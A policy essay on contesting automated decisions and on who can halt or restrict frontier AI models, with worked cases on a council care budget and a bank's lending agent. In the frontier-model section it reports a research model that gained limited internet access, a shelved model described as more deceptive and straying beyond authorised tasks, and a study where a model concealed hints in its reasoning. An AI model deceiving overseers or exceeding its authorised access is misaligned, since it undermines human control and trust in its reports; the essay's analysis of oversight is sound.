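Institutions other than appeal bodies can check an appeal body. A court can correct its legal mistakes, an auditor can have some of its cases decided again, and a legislature can change the rules it applies. None of these needs to be superior to the others in every respect. The auditor, for example, might have no power to change a ruling but could show that the appeal body wrongly rejects one case in five.

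The deployer also needs a way to challenge rulings. In the two-stage example, about 47 people win cases they should have lost. If only affected people could appeal further, reviewers would learn that mistakes in those people's favor are never appealed. But a deployer with a large legal budget could use appeals to wear people down, so it should have to carry out a ruling while challenging it, as American insurers often must after external medical review. If the council later won against Ines, it could reduce her care from that date without charging her for the hours she had already received.

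### When two bodies disagree

Sometimes the findings of two bodies only seem to conflict. A regulator may find that the care algorithm meets its legal requirements while an appeal body finds that Ines's budget is too low. Both can be right, because a lawful tool can still make a mistake about one person. The council can comply with both findings.

Conflict arises when two bodies answer the same question about the same case. The simplest solution is to allow only one route at a time. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman normally can't investigate a complaint that the person could take to a tribunal. The EU's Digital Services Act lets a platform refuse to take part in a second dispute about the same content on the same grounds. These rules prevent contradictory rulings and stop people from trying one body after another until they win. They also disadvantage people who pick the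 wrong body first, so that body should forward a misdirected case without making the person miss a deadline.

Bodies with equal powers need someone to settle their disagreements. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base usually leads an investigation, but authorities elsewhere can object to its draft decision. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the authorities, gives a binding ruling. Ireland's authority had proposed to fine WhatsApp at most €50 million for telling people too little about how it used their data. After the board ruled on the other authorities' objections, the fine announced in September 2021 was €225 million. The procedure prevented the authority closest to the company from settling the matter alone.

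The bodies also need a rule for what happens while they disagree, and a reasonable one is to follow whichever decision would be easier to undo if it proved wrong. The council would lose £150 a week by giving Ines 14 hours when she needed only 8, but if it gave her 8 and she needed 14, nobody could later supply the washing and meals she missed. For a tool that affects thousands of people, the same rule might favour suspending one feature, but it wouldn't favour suspending the whole tool if that left new applicants without any care.

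### From one case to the system

If an appeal body's rulings applied only to the 12 clients who complained, even a perfect body would not help the other 288. Robodebt likewise continued despite tribunal rulings against it because those rulings applied only to the people who had appealed.

Precedent is the oldest remedy. If the appeal body rules that the council can't make the deduction when a child never visits, the ruling could bind the council in every similar case, though the body would have to publish its reasons. Precedent works better for rules than for facts, since a finding about whether Ines can climb stairs doesn't affect anyone else's budget. A deployer can avoid a precedent by conceding the cases it expects to lose, but the appeal body could prevent this by granting the claimant's request and still ruling on the general point.

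Mandatory reporting makes conceded cases visible. Abiri proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes, along with periodic reviews of recurring problems. But a register does not correct these problems by itself. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, likewise argue that AI incident reports can reveal patterns of harm but remain a "passive exercise" unless they lead to prevention and redress.

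The law could require the regulator to open an inquiry when enough appeals succeed for the same reason. The overall overturn rate would be a poor trigger. If the appeal body heard 400 cases and overturned 80, the 12 about the deduction would hardly affect the total, but they would stand out in a count by reason. If one appeal in five normally succeeds, five appeals made for the same reason would all succeed by chance only about once in 3,000 times. A regulator that tracked 100 reasons this way would have about a 3% chance of a false alarm. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so a run of wins would justify an inquiry but wouldn't prove the rule wrong. Cases the council concedes would have to count as wins, or it could avoid the inquiry by settling the fifth case.

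If only appeals trigger an inquiry, errors that nobody appeals will be missed, so the regulator would still need to check random samples. Other organisations could also trigger an inquiry. In British financial services, approved consumer groups can send the regulator a "super-complaint" about a practice that harms many customers, and the regulator has 90 days to publish a response. It may decide to do nothing, but it has to give reasons.

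An inquiry should also shift responsibility for acting from the clients to the council. Until then, each client has to discover the deduction and challenge it. Once the regulator has found the deduction unlawful, the council could be required to search its records for everyone affected and recalculate all 300 budgets by a fixed date. If the council thought some of the 288 should keep the smaller budget, it would have to show why in each case.

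## Who can halt or restrict a frontier model

Releasing a new AI model to the public is harder to reverse than cutting Ines's budget, because every cut leaves a file that somebody else can reopen. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its developer decides whether to continue training it, release it, keep it running or give more people access. Any of these decisions can affect millions of people, including many who never use the model.

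The developer has a conflict of interest, because waiting costs it money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in about $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing for the company's November public share sale disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A model that isn't on sale doesn't help pay for those leases. Rivals add to the pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks worse.

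Suppose a developer would earn $1 billion by releasing a model a month early. Another month of safety work would cut the chance of an accident costing $100 billion from 2% to 0.5%, which reduces the expected harm by $1.5 billion. If those are the only effects, waiting is worthwhile. But if the developer would pay for only a tenth of any accident, waiting saves it an expected $150 million and costs it $1 billion, so it releases the model. An outside body could make the opposite mistake. If customers would also lose $1 billion in benefits during the month, waiting costs $2 billion in total, and an overseer that counted only accidents would block a release that should go ahead.

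### When developers have stopped themselves

Developers can reply that they have already given up time and money for safety. The table lists four examples from 2026. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and alignment means getting a model to behave as its developer intends.

| When | What the developer stopped | Its stated reason |
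|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on its newest model | A security incident in July, and signs that a coming model had dangerous hacking skills |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in alignment tests |
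| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment; no incident |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains the company's August pause. Its new monitoring also added about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic saw no need to pause at that point.

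The September pause tested how quickly OpenAI could stop a model. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitoring software detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reported the delay while American lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches.

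OpenAI has since built a central halt system for its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also does so if the halt system itself breaks down. This is a big technical improvement, but somebody at OpenAI still has to decide to stop the job. In September, most of the two and a half hours passed after a person had started looking, and a faster switch wouldn't have shortened the time staff spent deciding.

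The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI held back a planned product over its own test results. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of company standards, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

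Anthropic's training delay did not follow an incident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chief executive called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

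Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). They want a much longer, international slowdown, and their estimate depends on their model of AI progress. But a small effect is plausible because the delay applies to only one stage at one company. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its rivals are still training.

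These cases show that developers sometimes hold back. They are weaker evidence that developers hold back whenever they should, because they usually leave no public record of pauses they considered and rejected. Each developer also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

A developer can also withdraw its promises. Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to halting development if its models outgrew its ability to control them. In February 2026, the company replaced that commitment with non-binding plans.

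Developers themselves say it is hard to hold back alone. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that rival companies might agree on a voluntary pause, though agreement could be difficult to reach. OpenAI later proposed common limits on AI capabilities, which developers could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Whether the limits would stop any developer depends on where the first one is set and how a developer passes the check, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal settles neither.

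### Overseers inside the companies

The bodies that might overrule a developer differ mainly in what they can order.

| Body | Strongest power | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt a release | The board of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replace a majority of the board | The existing trustees |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Report what they find | The developer |
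| European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | EU governments and Parliament |
| Attorneys general of California and New York | Seek fines for breaking disclosure and safety-planning laws | Voters |

OpenAI's committee has the most direct power. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but was only an observer on the company's board. The foundation's other directors at the time sat on both boards.

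The foundation also has a financial interest. It received about a quarter of OpenAI in the restructuring, so a halt that lowered the company's value would leave the foundation with less money for its charitable work. There doesn't seem to be a public case of the committee blocking a release that managers wanted. This could be because managers anticipate its objections, as the GPT-6.1 decision might suggest, or because the committee rarely objects.

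Anthropic's trust works less directly. Its main power in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is to elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. The trustees also get advance notice of certain important board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), however, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

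If the trustees think a new model is too dangerous to release, they first have to persuade the directors they elected, who must then outvote the others. If those directors disagree, the trustees can replace them and hope the new ones act in time. This might work for a release planned months ahead, but it would be too slow for a model already causing harm.

An empty seat can weaken even this power. In early October 2026, the board had seven seats, four of them for directors elected by the trust, but one of those four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The chief executive, Amodei, broke ties, so he would have decided if the trust's three directors had voted to stop a release and the other three had voted to go ahead. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

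The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which makes them more independent than most company directors. They include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). One of the five seats was empty in late October. Before Stubbs joined, business ethics professor Ewan Kingston said the trust seemed short of expertise in keeping control of AI systems.

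Whether anyone can overrule the trust is harder to establish, because Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement when loops described its structure. Mowshowitz reads the share-sale filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trustees. The founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including electing the directors the trust doesn't choose. The trust isn't known to have stopped or delayed a model, and it didn't publicly object when Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt.

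Legal power may also fail when people need it most. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, after concluding that he was not consistently candid with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The dispute was about trust in Altman, so it didn't directly test a board's power to halt a model, but a board that tried to block a valuable release might face similar pressure from employees and investors.

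### Auditors who can look but not stop

The White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

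The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts might not specify what to test against. Each company also hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before an experiment assigned auditors at random. If only six companies needed frontier model audits, an auditor would have even more to lose by annoying a client than the auditors in Gujarat did.

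Audits are still worth having, because outsiders can't sensibly halt a model if they don't know what it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes going further than periodic visits, with laws that require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. An evaluator who sees the tests as they happen is harder to mislead than one who gets a finished report, but is also more likely to befriend the people who run them.

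Others have proposed separate institutions. AVERI, a research institute founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has suggested several levels of audit, from limited checks to ones strict enough for rival countries to rely on. A 2025 Californian bill, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. This would reward developers for agreeing to outside checks, but it could leave injured people without compensation if the certifier missed something. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as arguing the opposite, that complying with AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability.

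Auditors also need evidence to examine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI concedes that these are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. An auditor might therefore be able to confirm that a developer followed its own plan, but not that the plan is good enough.

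### What governments can order

The European Commission has the clearest public power to stop a frontier model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it would use that power in roughly this order:

1. It asks the developer for documents.
2. If these don't settle the matter, or if independent scientists have warned of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.
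3. It can discuss the problem with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.
4. Where necessary, it can require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There doesn't seem to be a public case of the Commission restricting or recalling a model so far, which is unsurprising after four months. Some older models also have until August 2027 to meet the rules.

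The Commission has no commercial interest in a particular model, but its power to restrict, withdraw or recall models is better suited to those on the European market than to those still in training. That power would have been of little use in September, when OpenAI's problem arose in a training run before any release.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

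California's SB 53 gives no state official the power to stop a release. Each developer writes the framework it has to follow and can change it if it publishes the reasons. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI uses a separate Preparedness Framework for its own decisions about severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI's most important internal standard may therefore be stricter than anything the state can enforce.

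New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new state office will oversee them. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators agreed to drop that ban, bringing the law closer to California's. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but California's governor vetoed it in 2024.

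Both states' laws therefore rely mostly on disclosure. Publicity can restrain a company that worries about its reputation, and an incident report may give legislators a reason to act. Neither helps much if a developer discloses a risk honestly and releases the model anyway. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to control the pace of AI development. He wants a federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas, but Congress has not yet passed such a law.

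### A request to stop cryptography research

Governments can also simply ask companies to pause or limit their work. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the agency wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The two companies had found weaknesses in the encryption that protects private data and told the government about them.

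The companies replied publicly in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they announced no pause. The NSA therefore got some of the caution it wanted, but not the pause that was reportedly its main request. The restrictions may not have been a response to that request, since the companies had their own reasons not to publish a way to break encryption.

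The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it helps protect American communications and spies on foreign ones. It could benefit from a weakness that only it and two American companies know about, while everyone else would be safer if somebody fixed it. The request may still have been sincere, since publishing an attack before people can defend against it would be dangerous. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She reasoned that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

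A binding order would have stopped the research more reliably and made the NSA's conflict of interest more serious. If the law allowed such orders, someone without an intelligence mission would need to approve them. A judge with access to cryptographic experts could hear the case in private and set a date to reconsider it.

### When the government is the customer

The state's conflict of interest was clearer in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that fire without human involvement. The government reportedly threatened to cut the company off or to compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence.

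At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on American systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Meanwhile, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

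The Pentagon had a reasonable argument. Unlike a private supplier, an elected government answers to voters for how it uses force. If a developer could withdraw a model during a military operation, its managers would have a kind of veto over national defence. Anthropic could reply that any supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and that the Pentagon could buy from another supplier, as it then did.

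Whoever was right, the government was acting as a customer that wanted fewer restrictions. It used its power to punish a developer for keeping safeguards, whereas advocates of outside control usually assume the state will demand more of them. If officials could also have halted Anthropic's models for everyone on safety grounds, the company might have given in for fear of losing its whole business, even without an explicit threat.

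Lawmakers could make it harder for a government to abuse the power to halt a model by giving that power to a body that doesn't buy AI for the government or take orders from the departments that do. They could let this body stop or restrict a model but not order a developer to remove a safeguard or serve a particular customer. They could also require it to publish its reasons and defend them in court. A determined government might still abuse the power, but it would have to break more rules in public.

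### Models that nobody can recall

A halt order doesn't work on a model that has already spread. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Some developers publish their weights. An order against such a developer can stop new downloads from its own site, but existing copies keep working. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can also ignore an order. Anthropic gave better protection of its weights as one of the two main reasons for its delay.

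Any outside check on an open-weight model has to come before release. That is a good reason to test such models more carefully, but not to ban them all, because open weights also let independent researchers study a model without the developer's permission. The threshold for blocking a release should depend on what the model adds. If criminals could already do the same harm with an older, freely available model, blocking the new one would achieve little.

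Developers in other countries also limit what a halt can achieve. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the Anthropic chief's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only the United States halted work on a dangerous capability for two years, another country's developers could reach it within the first year. The months gained could still be valuable if defenders used them to fix the software that the model would attack.

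### Stopping first and arguing later

A frontier model can do harm much faster than any appeal body can hold a hearing. An urgent medical review in the United States takes up to 72 hours, and California's ban on Waymo's driverless cars on freeways took effect within a week of the last incidents. A model working on thousands of tasks at once could do a lot of harm in either period.

Halting a model before hearing from the developer is easiest to justify during training, when the developer bears most of the cost. Suppose a one-day halt wastes $5 million of computing time, and failing to stop a real danger costs $1 billion. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.5%. But if the model is already on sale and a day without it costs users $500 million, the chance must exceed 50%. In that case, an overseer should prefer a smaller step, such as turning off one ability,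 limiting access to vetted users or going back to an older version.

Someone outside the company also has to know there is a reason to stop. Few people can judge whether a strange test result is a warning or a fluke, and many of those people have worked for a developer. Outsiders have still done some of this work. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations of OpenAI's July incident, according to 日本時事新聞. But they investigated after the event and had no power to order anything. The Commission has that power, but it would normally have to ask for the evidence first.

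Embedded evaluators could close some of that gap if the law let them call a short halt. The law could, for example, let an evaluator stop a training run for three days and let only a regulator or a court extend the halt. A false alarm would cost the developer $15 million in the example above. The developer could ask for the evaluator's dismissal after repeated mistakes, but somebody else would decide. Three days is a short time for a regulator to understand a new model, and much shorter than the eleven days for which OpenAI stopped its most capable training in September.

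## Decisions made with a model that someone else controls

Many deployers rent a model from its developer, so the organisation that refuses someone may not control the model behind the refusal. Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, by the master's student Kerry Thornhill, describes an invented case. Mei Lau applies to a Hong Kong bank for a loan that requires a monthly income of HK$30,000. She qualifies, with HK$24,000 in salary and HK$6,000 from a regular client. But the bank uses an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps using other software. The agent mistakes the client's payments for transfers between Mei's own accounts and refuses her without human approval.

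Thornhill doesn't say who built the agent. Suppose a developer trained the underlying model, a vendor turned it into a lending agent, and the bank added its own instructions. Suppose also that the mistake began when the developer updated the model.

| Company | Can it reverse Mei's refusal? | Can it stop the mistake recurring? | Its interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Yes, for everyone who uses the model | One refusal hardly matters to it, and old versions cost money to run |
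| Vendor | No | Yes, for every bank that uses its agent | A fix improves the product, but admitting a fault invites claims |
| Bank | Yes | Only for its own applicants | It loses a good customer, but saves the cost of checking |

Only the bank can reverse the refusal, because only the bank can grant the loan. But if ten banks use the agent and each wrongly refuses 40 people a month in this way, a correction at Mei's bank would prevent only 40 of the 400 wrong refusals a month, while the vendor could prevent them all.

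Unlike an insurer, the bank doesn't profit from a wrongful refusal. It may still leave the mistake uncorrected if the loan would earn HK$2,000 and an investigation would cost HK$3,000. It can also blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the developer's update, and the developer can reply that the vendor should have tested it. All three may be partly right, so Mei shouldn't have to work out which of them to complain to.

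### How well firms understand the AI they buy

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, suggests that many firms would struggle to investigate such a mistake. Bought-in AI made up 53% of the systems firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for systems they built. To make up for this, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts.

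Firms rated their own knowledge, and the regulators warned that changes in who responded limit comparisons with earlier years. Agents like the one at Mei's bank are still rare. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 2% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to be using agents within a year for tasks such as approving customer outcomes.

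British regulators have new powers over four cloud suppliers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle), but those powers concern the resilience of the suppliers' services. They don't give a borrower who has been refused a loan any way to question a model, and the banks remain responsible for checking what they buy.

### The records an outside reviewer needs

To find out what went wrong in Mei's case, an outside reviewer would need records from several companies.

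| Record | Who probably has it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Developer and vendor | Whether the mistake began with the update |
| Instructions to the agent | Vendor and bank, in part each | Whether somebody told it to exclude such payments |
| Inputs | Bank | Whether it saw the client's name |
| Tool actions | Vendor or bank | What it looked up and what came back |
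| Output and any human action | Bank | The reason for the refusal, and whether anyone checked it |

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority suggests that organisations consider logging every interaction between an agent and other systems. Such a log is better evidence than the agent's own explanation. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions they gave to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. When a hint changed its answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

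The reviewer in Thornhill's example needs much less and never has to examine the model. He reads Mei's bank statements, her contract with the client, the bank's rule and the saved account of the decision, sees the mistake and withdraws the reason for refusing her. The technical records matter more for finding out what caused the mistake and who else it affected.

### Running the case again

A reviewer might want to give the agent Mei's file again to see whether it still refuses her. The result can differ even if nobody has changed the model, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Developers can switch that off, but the order in which a chip adds rounded numbers may still depend on how many other requests it is handling. A different order can slightly change the total, which can change a word and everything after it. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at the AI company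 Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with the random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. They got 1,000 identical answers after rewriting parts of the software, which made it slower.

Mei's balance and credit record will also have changed a month later, so the reviewer needs the inputs the agent received, including the result of each lookup.

If the inputs were saved, rerunning the agent on them can help show whether chance affected Mei's result. If the agent refuses her in 14 of 20 runs, her result depended partly on chance, and a person should decide her case. If it refuses her in all 20, chance may still have affected the result, since an agent that approves her one time in seven would refuse her 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. Twenty refusals also would not show that the decision was right, because an agent can make the same mistake every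 time.

Developers also retire old models, after which the vendor and the bank usually can't run them. Testing the replacement would only show how a different model treats Mei's file. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore run a retired model for a reviewer, but the promise doesn't give reviewers a right to request this.

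Mei's appeal can go ahead because the reviewer doesn't need the old model. If the bank has kept its logs, it can also find other victims by searching for regular payments that the agent labelled as own-account transfers and checking who sent them. If the logs are gone, the reviewer needs a default rule. American medical reviewers can rule for the patient when an insurer withholds its file, but a loan granted by default could harm a borrower who can't afford it. A safer default would be for a person at the bank to decide the application again within a few days, without the agent.

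### Who answers for the decision

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. If Mei lived in the EU, the vendor would normally be the provider of the lending agent. The vendor would have to document how the agent works, make it record events automatically, and give the bank instructions for using it. The bank, as deployer, would have to monitor the agent and assign people to oversee it. Under Article 25, the bank would become the provider if it put its own name on the agent, changed it substantially, or turned a general-purpose system into a lending tool. The model's developer would mainly have to give the vendor documentation on what the model can and can't do.

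Starting in December 2027, the EU AI Act would require the vendor and the bank to each keep the lending system logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. That may be too short. Under EU rules, consumer dispute bodies must give people at least a year after they complain to a company to bring a dispute, and the logs could be gone by then.

Data protection law can apply to companies that supply the scores or models others use to make decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. The same might be true of a vendor whose AI agent effectively decides who gets a loan. The vendor could argue that SCHUFA scored people using its own data, whereas the vendor only processes data for the bank.

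In October 2026 the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, similarly suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Holding a bank accountable stops it from blaming its AI agent, but the bank may still be unable to explain a refusal if the vendor has the records.

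### Hong Kong's discussion paper

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, would also never accept the excuse that the machine did it when a bank's internal controls fail, its head of enforcement, Raymond Chan, said, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

The authority's discussion paper on AI agents sets out preliminary views and creates no new duties. It proposes that banks tell customers about agents, offer human help and review, keep meaningful human oversight, and make agents' actions traceable. Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, reports that the industry welcomed the paper but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult.

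Responding to the paper, Thornhill proposes a three-part test. A customer should be able to identify an important reason for the agent's action, have a practical way to investigate it, and get a reasoned answer from someone able to act on what they find.

A different version of Mei's case shows why the last part is difficult. The bank's rule excludes income from contracts that the client can end with less than 90 days' notice, and Mei's client has to give only 30. The agent applies the rule correctly, but when Mei asks why the whole payment should count as zero, the reviewer doesn't know. The refusal stands, and Thornhill would have the bank record Mei's objection as still open.

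Keeping the objection open would make it harder for the bank to count the case as solved just because the sum was right. It would also have helped Ines, whose council applied its deduction for adult children exactly as written. But the bank's own staff would still judge the objection, and Thornhill hasn't tested the proposal with real customers.

### When an AI company bans a user

AI developers are also deployers when they use automated systems to detect misuse and close accounts. Anthropic reported banning more than a million accounts in the second half of 2025. Users appealed tens of thousands of the bans, and the company reversed a small percentage of those. The bans may have been accurate, since many such accounts belong to spammers, or the company's reviewers may have trusted its software too much. Outsiders would have to check a random sample to find out.

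Anthropic and OpenAI both let banned users appeal, but each company decides the appeals itself. A company that bans a good customer loses revenue, but only $240 a year on a $20-a-month subscription. A case at the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service costs about $1,500, so outside review of every ban would be hard to justify. It might be worthwhile for someone who loses years of work or a livelihood.

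The EU's dispute bodies for social media mostly don't cover bans from AI services. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that definition. A public gallery where users share chatbots or videos might, and a suspension from Facebook or X is covered even if the account also gave access to an AI assistant. The Act's extra rules for very large search engines wouldn't help banned ChatGPT users either, because they don't include Article 21.

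A banned user in the EU could instead rely on the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions, as Uber's drivers did. This might work for a freelance programmer who needs the account to earn a living, but probably not for someone who used the chatbot for recipes.

Developers can also cut off other companies. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than five days' notice, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A supplier can reasonably refuse to serve a rival, but a vendor can then lose, within days, the model that its customers' decisions depend on.

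### Contracts that let a ruling take effect

An outside ruling in Mei's favour would bind the bank. The vendor and developer might have no duty to help carry it out unless their contracts required them to. Useful terms would include:

- The vendor labels every decision with the model version and instructions in use, and warns the bank before either changes.
- Each company keeps its records until the deadline for complaints has passed, and longer if someone complains.
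- The vendor and developer answer an outside reviewer's requests directly, within a fixed time.
- The developer keeps a retired model available for testing during the same period.
- The vendor corrects any fault that a final ruling identifies and tells the other banks that use the agent.
- The bank can switch the agent off and decide by hand without paying a penalty.

A small bank couldn't demand all this from a frontier developer, so regulators would probably have to require it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has done something similar since January 2025. It requires contracts for technology that supports a bank's critical functions to give the bank and its supervisors rights of access and audit. Lawmakers could extend those rights to bodies that hear customers' appeals.

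Vendors and developers may object that their instructions and tests are trade secrets. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in February 2025, in a case brought by an Austrian woman who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. An appeal body could likewise read the vendor's instructions in confidence. It would not need a copy of the model's weights, because the developer could run the tests on its own computers while the reviewer watched.

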